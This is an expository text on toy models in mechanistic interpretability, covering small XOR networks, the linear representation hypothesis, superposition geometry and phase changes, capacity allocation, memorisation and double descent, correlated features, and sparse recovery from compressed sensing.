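# Toy models and mathematical theory in mechanistic interpretability

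## What are toy models and mathematical theory for in interpretability?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, including what they represent internally and the steps that turn one representation into the next. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of parameters, and nobody writes down the resulting algorithm. Much of the field examines large existing models directly. In a smaller part of it, researchers work more like mathematicians. They reduce a problem to its simplest form, work out exactly what happens there, and then ask how much of the answer holds in larger networks. A *toy model* here is a small network trained to isolate one phenomenon, using synthetic data whose structure the experimenter knows in advance.

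### A network small enough to read

The exclusive-or function, XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The following network computes it:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y = h₁ + h₂

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The two *neurons*, h₁ and h₂, each multiply the inputs by numbers called *weights*, add the results and apply the ReLU. The weights are 1 and −1 into each neuron, and 1 and 1 from the neurons to the output. The neurons' values on a given input are their *activations*, which change with the input, while the weights don't change after training. On the input (1, 0), the activations are (1, 0) and the output is 1. On (1, 1), both activations and the output are zero.

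A network with one layer of d such neurons computes f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), where wⱼ and aⱼ are the weights into and out of neuron j, and the bias bⱼ is a constant. Without the ReLU, f would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, which cannot compute XOR. In practice, gradient descent finds the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly shifting them in whatever direction reduces the error.

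Reverse engineering a network means working back from its weights to an algorithm that a person can follow. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three steps: decompose the network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and test the hypothesis. All three are easy for the XOR network. The parts are the two neurons, and the first seems to detect "x₁ is on and x₂ is off". If that is right, deleting it should change the output only on (1, 0), and it does.

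The testing step matters because behaviour alone does not settle the mechanism. Here is a second network for the same task:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),  y = h₁ − 2h₂

Its first neuron counts how many inputs are on, and its second responds only when both are. This network also gives the right answer on all four inputs, but the two networks can differ on other inputs. On (½, ½), the first network returns 0 and this one returns 1. Training also produces different solutions. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) ran gradient descent on XOR from random starting points and obtained six distinct two-neuron ReLU networks, which fell into two families that compute different functions. For each network, they measured how similarly it responds to the two inputs in every pair. These similarity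 patterns were nearly uncorrelated between the two families.

The problem gets worse when networks have spare neurons, because even networks that compute exactly the same function can then have nearly uncorrelated patterns. This can happen because a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero adds activity without affecting the output. Theiss and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute a given function makes the pattern unique again. So activations can be a sound guide to the computation, but researchers have to check that they are.

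### Features and directions

For each input, the hidden layer of the XOR network produces two numbers, the coordinates of a point in the plane. Similarly, a layer of d neurons produces a point in a d-dimensional space, called its activation space. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. If n features have directions W₁, …, Wₙ and are present with strengths s₁, …, sₙ, the activations are the sum s₁W₁ + … + sₙWₙ. A later neuron can read off feature i by taking the inner product of the activations with Wᵢ, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Neurons already combine their inputs with their weights in this way, which is one of the main reasons to expect features to correspond to directions.

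The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but then an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" would qualify as much as either one. The second counts only properties that humans understand, but a protein-folding model could well rely on a chemical structure that nobody has yet recognised. The third, which they prefer but admit is slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define a feature in a more testable way, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and, when altered, changes the related behaviour.

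The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features are directions. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors language models use to represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Researchers have since trained simple linear classifiers that read many concepts from activations, and have steered models' behaviour by adding a single direction. These results support a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are represented linearly. Sharkey and colleagues say the strong version, that all concepts are, is false for at least some models, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Most of the mathematics of superposition assumes the hypothesis.

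### Why reading neuron by neuron stalled

If features are directions, we still need to know which directions. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special, so features might line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Not every part of a network has one. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Rotating that vector, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful.

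Early work concentrated on parts of networks where the axes are special. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) proposed understanding InceptionV1, an image classifier, by studying its neurons and the weights between them one at a time. This worked for some neurons, such as those that detect curves at particular orientations. Seven lines of evidence support this reading, from the images that activate the neurons most to a reimplementation in which the researchers set all the weights by hand and largely reproduced the original neurons' behaviour.

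But the same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called *polysemantic*. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Such neurons are not rare. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of them, under 2 percent. Some of the other neurons may each track a single unfamiliar concept. A commenter on the essay gives the example of a direction that tracks entropy. It rises with temperature and also when two gases mix,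 so to someone who knows little thermodynamics it looks like it tracks two unrelated things.

The leading explanation came from work on the same image classifier. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer. In the next layer, the network spread the detector's signal over a number of neurons that mostly detected dogs. The researchers called this *superposition* and suggested that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together. The term now means, more exactly, representing more features than dimensions (n > d) by giving them directions that are not all orthogonal.

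A small example of superposition has three features in two dimensions, with unit-length directions at 120 degrees to one another. The inner product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, reading it gives 1 and reading either of the others gives −½, although both are inactive. This false signal is called *interference*, and a ReLU removes it because it is negative. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, their readings each drop from 1 to ½, which a ReLU can't correct. Superposition therefore causes little error only when few features are active at once.

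In general, we can write the directions as the columns of a matrix W. The entries of WᵀW are the inner products of every pair of directions, and the off-diagonal entries measure the interference. Elhage and colleagues define a linear representation as being in superposition when WᵀW is not invertible, which is always true when n exceeds d.

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, if activations can be negative, two neurons might represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, but adding and subtracting their activations would separate the features perfectly, because there are only as many features as dimensions. Under superposition there are more features than dimensions, so no rotation can do this. Barez and colleagues therefore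 still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons formed even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

### Three habits from mathematics

When a large network's neurons turn out to be the wrong units, the right ones are hard to find by inspection because there is no known answer to check against. One response is to solve the smallest case exactly. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues, who had found large transformers intractable, began with one that has no layers between input and output. It predicts from the current word alone, so it can at best learn which words tend to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). One layer of attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text, adds patterns in which an earlier word also affects the prediction. With a second layer, pairs of components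 appear that explain how these small models pick up patterns from the text in front of them. To keep the models simple, the researchers left out ordinary neuron layers, an omission they called a major weakness.

Physicists use the hydrogen atom in this way, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Their example in deep learning is the deep linear network, a network without ReLUs, whose training theorists can solve exactly under suitable assumptions. Deep linear networks learn the strongest relationships between input and output first, and ordinary networks often behave similarly. Still, they acknowledge that each current nonlinear toy model captures only part of what happens in training, and that nobody has unified these models. They also expect a theory fitted to realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, which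 is a reason to doubt that a toy network is just a small version of a large one.

Another habit is to look for coordinates that make a problem simple. If we write t = x₁ − x₂, the first XOR network computes |t|, a function of one variable instead of two. Elhage and colleagues did something similar for attention. Standard code stacks the outputs of a layer's attention heads, its parallel units, and multiplies them by one large matrix, because that runs fast. They rewrote the same arithmetic as a sum with one term per head. Multiplying out the layers then turns the whole model into a sum of paths from input to output, which computes the same thing but is easier to understand. The analysis of networks that learn modular addition also depends on a change of coordinates, to sines and cosines.

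Mathematicians also ask for a proof or a bound. For example, two neurons are enough to compute XOR, and a short proof shows that one is not. A single ReLU neuron forms the sum z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and as z grows, the neuron's contribution to the output either never falls or never rises. The four inputs give z the values 0, w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂. The pairs (0, w₁ + w₂) and (w₁, w₂) have the same midpoint, so one pair lies inside the other. XOR requires equal outputs at the two outer values, so the output must be constant between them. But XOR also requires a different output at the inner pair, so one neuron can't compute it, whatever its weights. No number of failed training runs could have established this. Questions like this predate the field, and Barez and colleagues trace them to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose 1969 results on what certain architectures cannot represent contributed to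 a temporary decline in neural-network research.

### Experiments, constructions and theorems about training

The weights written out above for XOR are a *construction*. They prove that a two-neuron network can compute XOR, but they don't show whether training would find them. The most famous result of this kind is universal approximation, which the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* presents as a guarantee that for any function, some neural network computes it or comes close. Some constructions are far removed from practice. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes proofs about how much a network can memorise, in which the constructions pack data into the binary digits of individual weights. These constructions often need weights too large or too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to store, and training probably never produces anything like them.

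A toy model is an experiment in which someone trains a network and examines the result. The finding holds for the data, optimiser and starting points used. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) reports that, on XOR and a harder variant, gradient descent using a few examples at a time can succeed with two hidden neurons, while methods that use the whole dataset at every step sometimes get stuck. On the harder variant, networks with four ReLU neurons still reached zero training error in only about two-thirds of runs.

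A *theorem about training* is rarer and harder to prove, because it has to follow the weights from their random start to wherever they end up. *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (2018) contains one for a problem modelled on XOR. The network must learn to respond to four patterns, and it learns a pattern only if some neuron's random starting weights already point in the right direction. All four patterns have such a neuron with probability one in four in the theorem's small network. Otherwise, gradient descent settles at a local minimum, a point that no small change improves, with at least one pattern still wrong. Training therefore fails with probability at least 0.75, though weights that solve the problem may well exist.

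The weights that training reaches can also differ from the best possible weights. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes small networks trained on tasks such as taking the absolute value of each input, which a network can solve perfectly with a single meaning per neuron. With many settings, the networks got stuck at a small but nonzero error. Wider networks reached zero error, but their neurons were still polysemantic. A theorem about the optimum would not have predicted either outcome without a proof that training reaches that optimum.

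These differences matter for superposition. Constructing weights that let d neurons compute far more than d features shows that this is possible, but it is weak evidence that language models do it. If a trained toy network does it, then training can produce the effect under those conditions. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing of their 2022 experiments that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

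### The question of formal training

The algebra above is school level. Other parts of the literature draw on compressed sensing, complexity theory and the representation theory of groups, which people mostly learn through university study or research in mathematics, theoretical computer science or mathematical physics. Simon and colleagues think newcomers to deep learning theory need "some mathematical maturity", but that the barrier to entry could be much lower. Sharkey and colleagues want more formal foundations for interpretability, but accept that progress is possible without them and that even confused concepts can be useful. Which of the main results in this area depended on formal training of this kind, and which could a careful experimenter have reached without it?

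## Why does a small network store more features than it has dimensions?

By 2022, superposition was a plausible explanation for polysemantic neurons, but nobody had clearly shown that networks learn it. Elhage and colleagues tested whether they do, using synthetic features. They trained small networks to compress n numbers into d dimensions, with n larger than d, and then reconstruct the numbers. Each number is one feature, and the researchers could read what the network does with it directly from the weights.

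### The model and its data

The network multiplies the input x by a matrix W with d rows and n columns, where column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. To reconstruct the input, it multiplies the result by the transpose of W, adds a bias to each output and applies a ReLU:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Written out for a single feature, this is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own signal, and the sum is the interference from the other features.

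In the synthetic data, each feature is active with probability q, independently of the others. An active feature takes a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A low q reflects the rarity of most properties in real data. For example, few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King. Some properties are also more useful than others, so the researchers gave each feature an importance Iᵢ. Training minimises the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², the squared reconstruction error weighted by importance.

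One experiment put five features of varying importance into two dimensions. When every feature was always active (q = 1), the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. Without the ReLU, it would do this at any q, much like principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method of compressing data onto the directions in which it varies most. At q = 0.2, the ReLU network represented four features as two *antipodal pairs*, in which one direction is the negative of the other, and dropped only the least important. At q = 0.1, all five features formed a pentagon. A network with 80 features in 20 dimensions showed a similar progression.

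Any network with n greater than d meets the paper's formal definition of superposition, because its WᵀW is never invertible. This includes the network that drops three of its five features, so the evidence for superposition here is the measured geometry. The researchers measured the length of each Wᵢ, which is near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it drops it, and how much the other features overlap with its direction. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that each feature overlaps with another and that some decoder can still recover it accurately. Dropped features fail the second condition.

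### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension, and we can compare the main strategies with school calculus.

Suppose W = (1, −1) and the biases are zero. The hidden layer holds the single number x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If at most one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active and x₁ is larger, the outputs are x₁ − x₂ and 0, so each is too low by x₂. The total squared error is twice the square of the smaller value. For two independent numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the square of the smaller averages 1/6, so the error averages 1/3. Both features are active with probability q², so the loss is q²/3.

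The network can instead keep only the first feature and use the bias to output the mean of the second, q/2. The loss is then the variance of x₂. The average of x₂² is q/3, so the variance is q/3 − q²/4.

The antipodal pair has the lower loss when q²/3 < q/3 − q²/4, or q < 4/7. At q = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 for the pair and 0.031 for the alternative. At q = 1, it is 0.333 for the pair and 0.083 for the alternative. The pair makes errors only when both features appear together, which happens with probability proportional to q², whereas a dropped feature causes an error every time it appears.

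The threshold also depends on importance. If the second feature has importance I, with I at most 1, the same comparison gives q < 4I/(2 + 5I). For a feature one-tenth as important as the first, the threshold is 0.16. So even a minor feature is worth storing if it is rare enough, because it then rarely interferes with the major one.

Elhage and colleagues plotted these results as a phase diagram, which shows the best strategy for each combination of q and relative importance. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and trained ten networks at each point. In both the calculated and trained diagrams, the network ignores the second feature in one region, stores it in superposition in another and gives it the whole dimension in a third. At each boundary, the loss curves of two strategies cross and the best weights jump from one strategy's values to the other's, which physicists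 call a first-order phase change. Three features in two dimensions gave a similar diagram.

These calculations compare a few hand-picked settings of the weights. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, solved the case exactly for a network without biases. When both features are important and often active, he found another solution, with W close to (1/√2, 1/√2). Both outputs are then the average of the two features. For equally important features, the loss of this solution is also q/3 − q²/4, so in a network with biases it ties with dropping one feature. McGrath also found that the best weights can shift smoothly between some of the solutions, so some boundaries in the diagram are not sharp. The exact optimum can also differ slightly from (1, −1), so 4/7 is the crossing point only for the weights compared here.

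### Why the ReLU makes the difference

For a network without a ReLU, the researchers adapted a formula from earlier work on deep linear networks:

L ∼ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. With two equally important features, the pair (1, −1) gives 0 for the first sum and 2 for the second. Keeping only one feature gives a lower total of 1. In general, a linear network never achieves a lower loss by representing more than d features.

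When q is small enough, nearly every input has at most one active feature. If only feature i is active, at strength 1, the squared error it causes in another output j of a model with a ReLU is ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)². A negative overlap therefore causes no error, and a negative bias also removes the error from small positive overlaps.

In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can avoid positive overlaps, and d antipodal pairs reach this limit. This is probably why antipodal pairs turn up so often in the experiments. Storing more than 2d features causes some positive interference. In a pentagon, neighbouring unit-length directions have an inner product of about 0.31. The trained networks have a slightly negative bias that cuts off some of this interference, and longer weight vectors that make up for the signal the bias removes.

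### Polygons and fractions of a dimension

The geometry turned out to be surprisingly regular in larger networks. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to unit length, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1. If the feature vectors have unit length, each feature in an antipodal pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each feature in an equilateral triangle scores 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3.

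As features become rarer, these fractions cluster at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8 rather than falling smoothly. These are the values for tetrahedra, triangles, antipodal pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms. (A square antiprism looks like a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees.) Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the problem of how mutually repelling electrons would settle on a sphere. The resemblance makes sense because the network also spreads points apart when all features are equally important.

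Larger arrangements often split into smaller ones at right angles to each other, so features in different groups don't interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions can form a triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair along the perpendicular axis. Each feature in the triangle then takes up 2/3 of a dimension and each feature in the pair takes up 1/2, which adds up to the three available dimensions.

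*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains why the shapes separate. It studies the d-by-d matrix WWᵀ because, unlike WᵀW, this matrix stays the same when the features are relabelled. In the paper's example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form the triangle, while "heads" and "tails" form the pair. Multiplying by WWᵀ stretches the triangle's plane by 3/2 and the pair's axis by 2. The plane and the axis are eigenspaces of WWᵀ, meaning subspaces that the matrix stretches by a single factor. Dividing a feature's squared length by its eigenspace's factor recovers the scores of 2/3 and 1/2. The paper proves that, in the toy model, features that together use all the available dimensions must each lie within one eigenspace.

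Training may not reach the shape with the lowest loss. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived an exact formula for the loss when exactly one feature is active at a time. They proved that in two dimensions, various regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. For six features in this limit, the hexagon has a loss of 0.048, while a pentagon that drops the sixth feature has a loss of 0.069. This qualifies a remark in the 2022 paper that networks will not arrange six independent features as a hexagon. But gradient descent lingered on plateaus near the critical points, and Chen and colleagues never saw it move from a pentagon to a hexagon.

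They did see this change when, instead of training the weights, they sampled them according to how well each set of weights explained a given dataset. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that draws on algebraic geometry, predicted that the hexagon would take over at about 600 training examples, and in the experiment it did so between 600 and 700.

### Capacity as a budget

*Toy Models of Superposition* treats the fraction of a dimension each feature gets mainly as something to measure. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls this fraction the feature's *capacity* and treats it as a limited resource to divide among features. Each feature's capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the total can't exceed d, the number of dimensions.

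Standard constrained optimisation gives the best way to divide the limited capacity among features. If two features each have part of a dimension, a little more capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for both, since otherwise moving capacity from one to the other would lower the loss. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss at less than this common rate, and a full dimension if even the last small amount reduces it at more than this rate. This explains why so many features end up with a capacity of exactly 0 or 1.

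If giving a feature more capacity helps less and less, the network does best by spreading its capacity over several features. If each addition helps more than the one before, the network does best by giving some features a full dimension each and dropping the rest, so superposition doesn't occur.

To work this out exactly, Scherlis and colleagues used a network that squares its neurons' inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Its task is to compute Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, with fewer neurons than features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

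(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where κ, the kurtosis, is the average of xᵢ⁴. The first sum measures how badly the network represents the true features, and the second measures interference. A feature that is rarely active must take large values when it is active to keep its variance at 1, and this raises κ. The first sum then matters more, so it becomes worth accepting interference to represent more features.

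Returns diminish exactly when κ is above 3. The network then drops features whose importance is below 2λ/(κ − 1), gives a full dimension to those whose importance is above λ, and stores the rest in superposition. Here λ is the common rate set by the size of the budget. If active features take values spread uniformly around zero, κ is 9/(5q), so superposition requires q to be below 3/5. This threshold is close to the 4/7 in the two-feature case, although the networks and tasks are different. At q = 0.1, κ is 18, and the network stores a feature in superposition if its importance is between about 12 and 100 percent of λ.

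They also proved that whenever a network uses its whole budget, its features fall into blocks that don't interfere with one another. The polygons and polyhedra of the ReLU network are small blocks, while the squaring network puts all its partly represented features into one large block with no particular shape. So the regular shapes depend on the architecture and the task, and are not a general consequence of superposition. Block size matters for interpretability because with small blocks, a suitable choice of axes leaves each neuron with only a few features, while in a large block every neuron mixes many.

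### Computing absolute values

The ReLU network only stores features and reconstructs them. To test whether a network could also compute with them, Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each feature. Active features now range from −1 to 1. The new network has a ReLU on its hidden layer as well as on its output, and separate weights into and out of the hidden neurons.

Normally each feature needs two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. The researchers then trained a network with 40 neurons on 100 features of steadily declining importance, although 40 neurons are only enough for 20 features at two neurons each. For q of 0.3 and above, every neuron served a single feature. At q = 0.1, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at q = 0.001 all of them were highly polysemantic. Between those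 two values, the neurons for the most important features tended to still serve a single feature.

In one of these networks, a single neuron serves two features. Its input weights are 2 from the first feature and −½ from the second, and its output weights are ½ to the first output and 2 to the second. If the first feature is active at strength x, the neuron's activation is 2x, which adds the correct x to the first output but a false 4x to the second. If the second feature is active at −x, the neuron adds the correct x to the second output and a false x/4 to the first. With weights of equal size, the false signal would be x in both cases. The unequal weights concentrate almost all the interference on the second output, where another neuron cancels it by pushing that output below zero. The output ReLU then sets the negative value to zero.

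This shows that training can produce neurons that help compute several nonlinear functions at once. Comparing losses across values of q doesn't measure how much extra computation these neurons provide, because changing q also changes the task. Later theory uses logic gates to study the limits of such computation.

### What the authors expected to generalise

Three outside groups reproduced the basic results, so a coding error is unlikely. The researchers thought superposition would probably carry over to real networks, along with the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. They were much less sure about the geometry, which they called "too elegant to be true" in some ways, and about the learning dynamics, in which features jump between fractions of a dimension during training.

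"Toy Models of Superposition" also links superposition to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes, and suggests that this link might generalise beyond toy networks. Because of interference, an attacker can slightly change many unrelated features and produce a large change in one output. In the toy networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

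Later evidence from larger networks is mixed. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) tested this on image classifiers. The number of features was estimated with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned directions. When the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, the classifiers became more robust while the number of features went up. The number went down only when the task was hard or the network was small. These estimates depend on how well the autoencoder finds the real features, although they closely matched the known number in toy models. Interference may still help attackers, but superposition can't fully explain the vulnerability.

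### Memorising small datasets

The 2022 networks were trained on fresh random data at every step, so they could not memorise it. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of T examples. It used 10,000 features, two dimensions and q = 0.001, and scaled each example to the same length.

When the network is trained on few examples, its feature directions look disordered, but the hidden activations for the T training examples form a regular polygon with T corners. The network has stored the examples themselves in superposition, which suits them well because no two ever appear at once. With many examples, the network represents five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignores the rest. Between these two regimes, its error on new data rises and then falls as examples are added. This is an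 instance of double descent, in which adding data or enlarging a model temporarily hurts performance.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, reproduced the three stages, but with different numbers. The pentagon appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the error in the middle stage reached 5,000 instead of about 1. Neither he nor the original researchers could find the cause. Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student, also found double descent with a tenth as many features and in several other variants. The transition therefore seems reliable, but not the exact number of examples at which it occurs.

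Jermyn then asked what determines when the network switches to real features. Changing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made no difference. The switch depended on how many times each feature appears in the dataset, and about ten times was enough. At q = 0.001, a dataset of 5,000 examples contains each feature about 5 times, and one of 20,000 contains each about 20 times. The pattern was less clean in networks with more dimensions.

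He also tried repeating a single example. Two or three copies in the training data made little difference. With five copies in a set of 30,000, the network stored that example alongside four real features, in place of the fifth. Memorised examples and general features can therefore compete for the same space.

### Thousands of features

When n is large, the fraction of features represented rises continuously with d, without the sharp jumps of the two-feature case. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the 2022 network on 10,000 equally important and equally common features, with 50 active at a time on average. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups even though they are statistically identical. Some have directions of substantial length, and the rest have directions of almost zero length. As d grows, more features join the first group, until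 the network represents all of them. Each feature is still either represented or not, as in the small cases.

Suppose a network has d dimensions and n possible features, of which about k are active at a time. The theory treats the represented directions as random instead of working out their exact arrangement, so interference behaves like random noise with variance roughly proportional to k/d. Dropping a feature adds a loss roughly proportional to k/n, however wide the network is. Representing it adds a loss roughly proportional to (k²/nd) log(n/k), which shrinks as d grows. The two losses become comparable when d equals k log(n/k), up to a constant factor, and the measured transitions follow this formula. The same expression appears in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering signals with few active entries. If some features are more common than others, the network must be wider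 to represent them all, because the common ones take up more space.

Large networks don't always represent as many features as they could. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), toy models with 10,240 features represent all of them in one training regime, but only about as many as the model has dimensions in another. Finding out which regime language models resemble requires studying the language models themselves.

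### Features that occur together

Most of these experiments assume independent features, which is unrealistic because, for example, "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same texts. Elhage and colleagues also tested features that always appear in pairs or larger groups. The networks represented such features in perpendicular directions if there was room, and side by side otherwise. With three pairs in two dimensions, the features formed a hexagon when q was low. As q rose, each pair merged into one direction, until the result matched PCA. Features that never appear together tended to point in opposite directions.

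The 2022 paper hinted that positive interference could be useful, but its main account treats interference as noise that a network should keep small and filter out. Prieto and colleagues show that this account is incomplete for correlated features. The averaging solution from the two-feature case, W = (1/√2, 1/√2), shows why. Each output is half of its own feature plus half of the other. This is no better than dropping one feature when the two are independent. But if they always take the same value x, each output is ½x + ½x = x, which is correct, and half of that signal comes from interference.

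This solution also needs smaller weights. Storing n features at full length requires a total squared weight of about n, but if the data vary in only d directions, a network can reconstruct them perfectly with a total of d. Weight decay therefore favours this solution.

To test this on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues trained the 2022 network on Wikipedia text. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage, so the true features are known but their correlations come from real language. In a network with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings form clusters. The clusters fade at 800 dimensions but return with weight decay. The twelve months form a circle, because each month tends to appear with its neighbours. A decoder without a ReLU could reconstruct the months almost perfectly, although no two of their directions are perpendicular.

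The network still needs the ReLU to recover many of the less frequent words. For example, "Beatles" is too rare to get much space of its own, and the network can hardly reconstruct it when it is the only word in the input. In 81 percent of real passages that contain it, the surrounding words improve the reconstruction. When similar words appear without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal. Of the words that the 800-dimensional network recovered well enough, the 522 most frequent needed only a linear decoder, while 4,073 needed a nonlinear one.

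According to Prieto and colleagues, the earlier experiments with correlated features missed this because the 2022 pairs were independent of one another. No small set of directions could summarise the data, so PCA could only merge the members of each pair. Real text has many overlapping correlations, which a few directions capture fairly well. Their results suggest that regular polygons are a special case that occurs when features are independent, but they don't yet have a full theory of when each kind of interference dominates. A circle doesn't prove that features are correlated. Networks trained on modular addition also form circles because they use sines and cosines for the calculation, even though the numbers in their training data are uncorrelated.

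Correlations also make the arrangement of features more consistent across training runs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between class directions in ten separately trained networks, each with six classes in two dimensions. The average correlation between the networks' angles was 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 with inputs correlated in pairs, and 0.92 with globally correlated inputs. When features are independent, chance largely determines which ones interfere with each other, but in real data much of that pattern may come from the data itself.

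## What did compressed sensing and sparse coding contribute?

A layer in superposition holds n features in only d numbers, so recovering the features means working backwards from d numbers to n. Researchers in statistics and signal processing studied this problem long before anyone applied it to language models. Compressed sensing addresses the case where we know the feature directions, which together form the *dictionary*, and only need to find which features are active and how strongly. In dictionary learning, which goes back to work on sparse coding in neuroscience, we also have to infer the dictionary from many examples of activations.

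An experimenter can read a toy model's dictionary off its weights, but a language model's dictionary is unknown, and sparse autoencoders have become the leading way to estimate it.

### Recovering features when the dictionary is known

Suppose the activations are h = Wx, where x lists the strengths of the n features. When n exceeds d, the dimension of h, infinitely many different x produce the same h. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. It represents red, green and blue by three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart. These sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours doesn't change h. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) therefore gives the same h as a salmon pink with (1, 2/3, 2/3). If we allow at most two active colours and no negative strengths, each h comes from exactly one x.

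Without the ban on negative strengths, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) would both be valid explanations of the same point. A classical condition for uniqueness uses the *spark* of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. As *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains, an explanation with k active features is unique if the spark is greater than 2k. The three colours have a spark of 3, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1.

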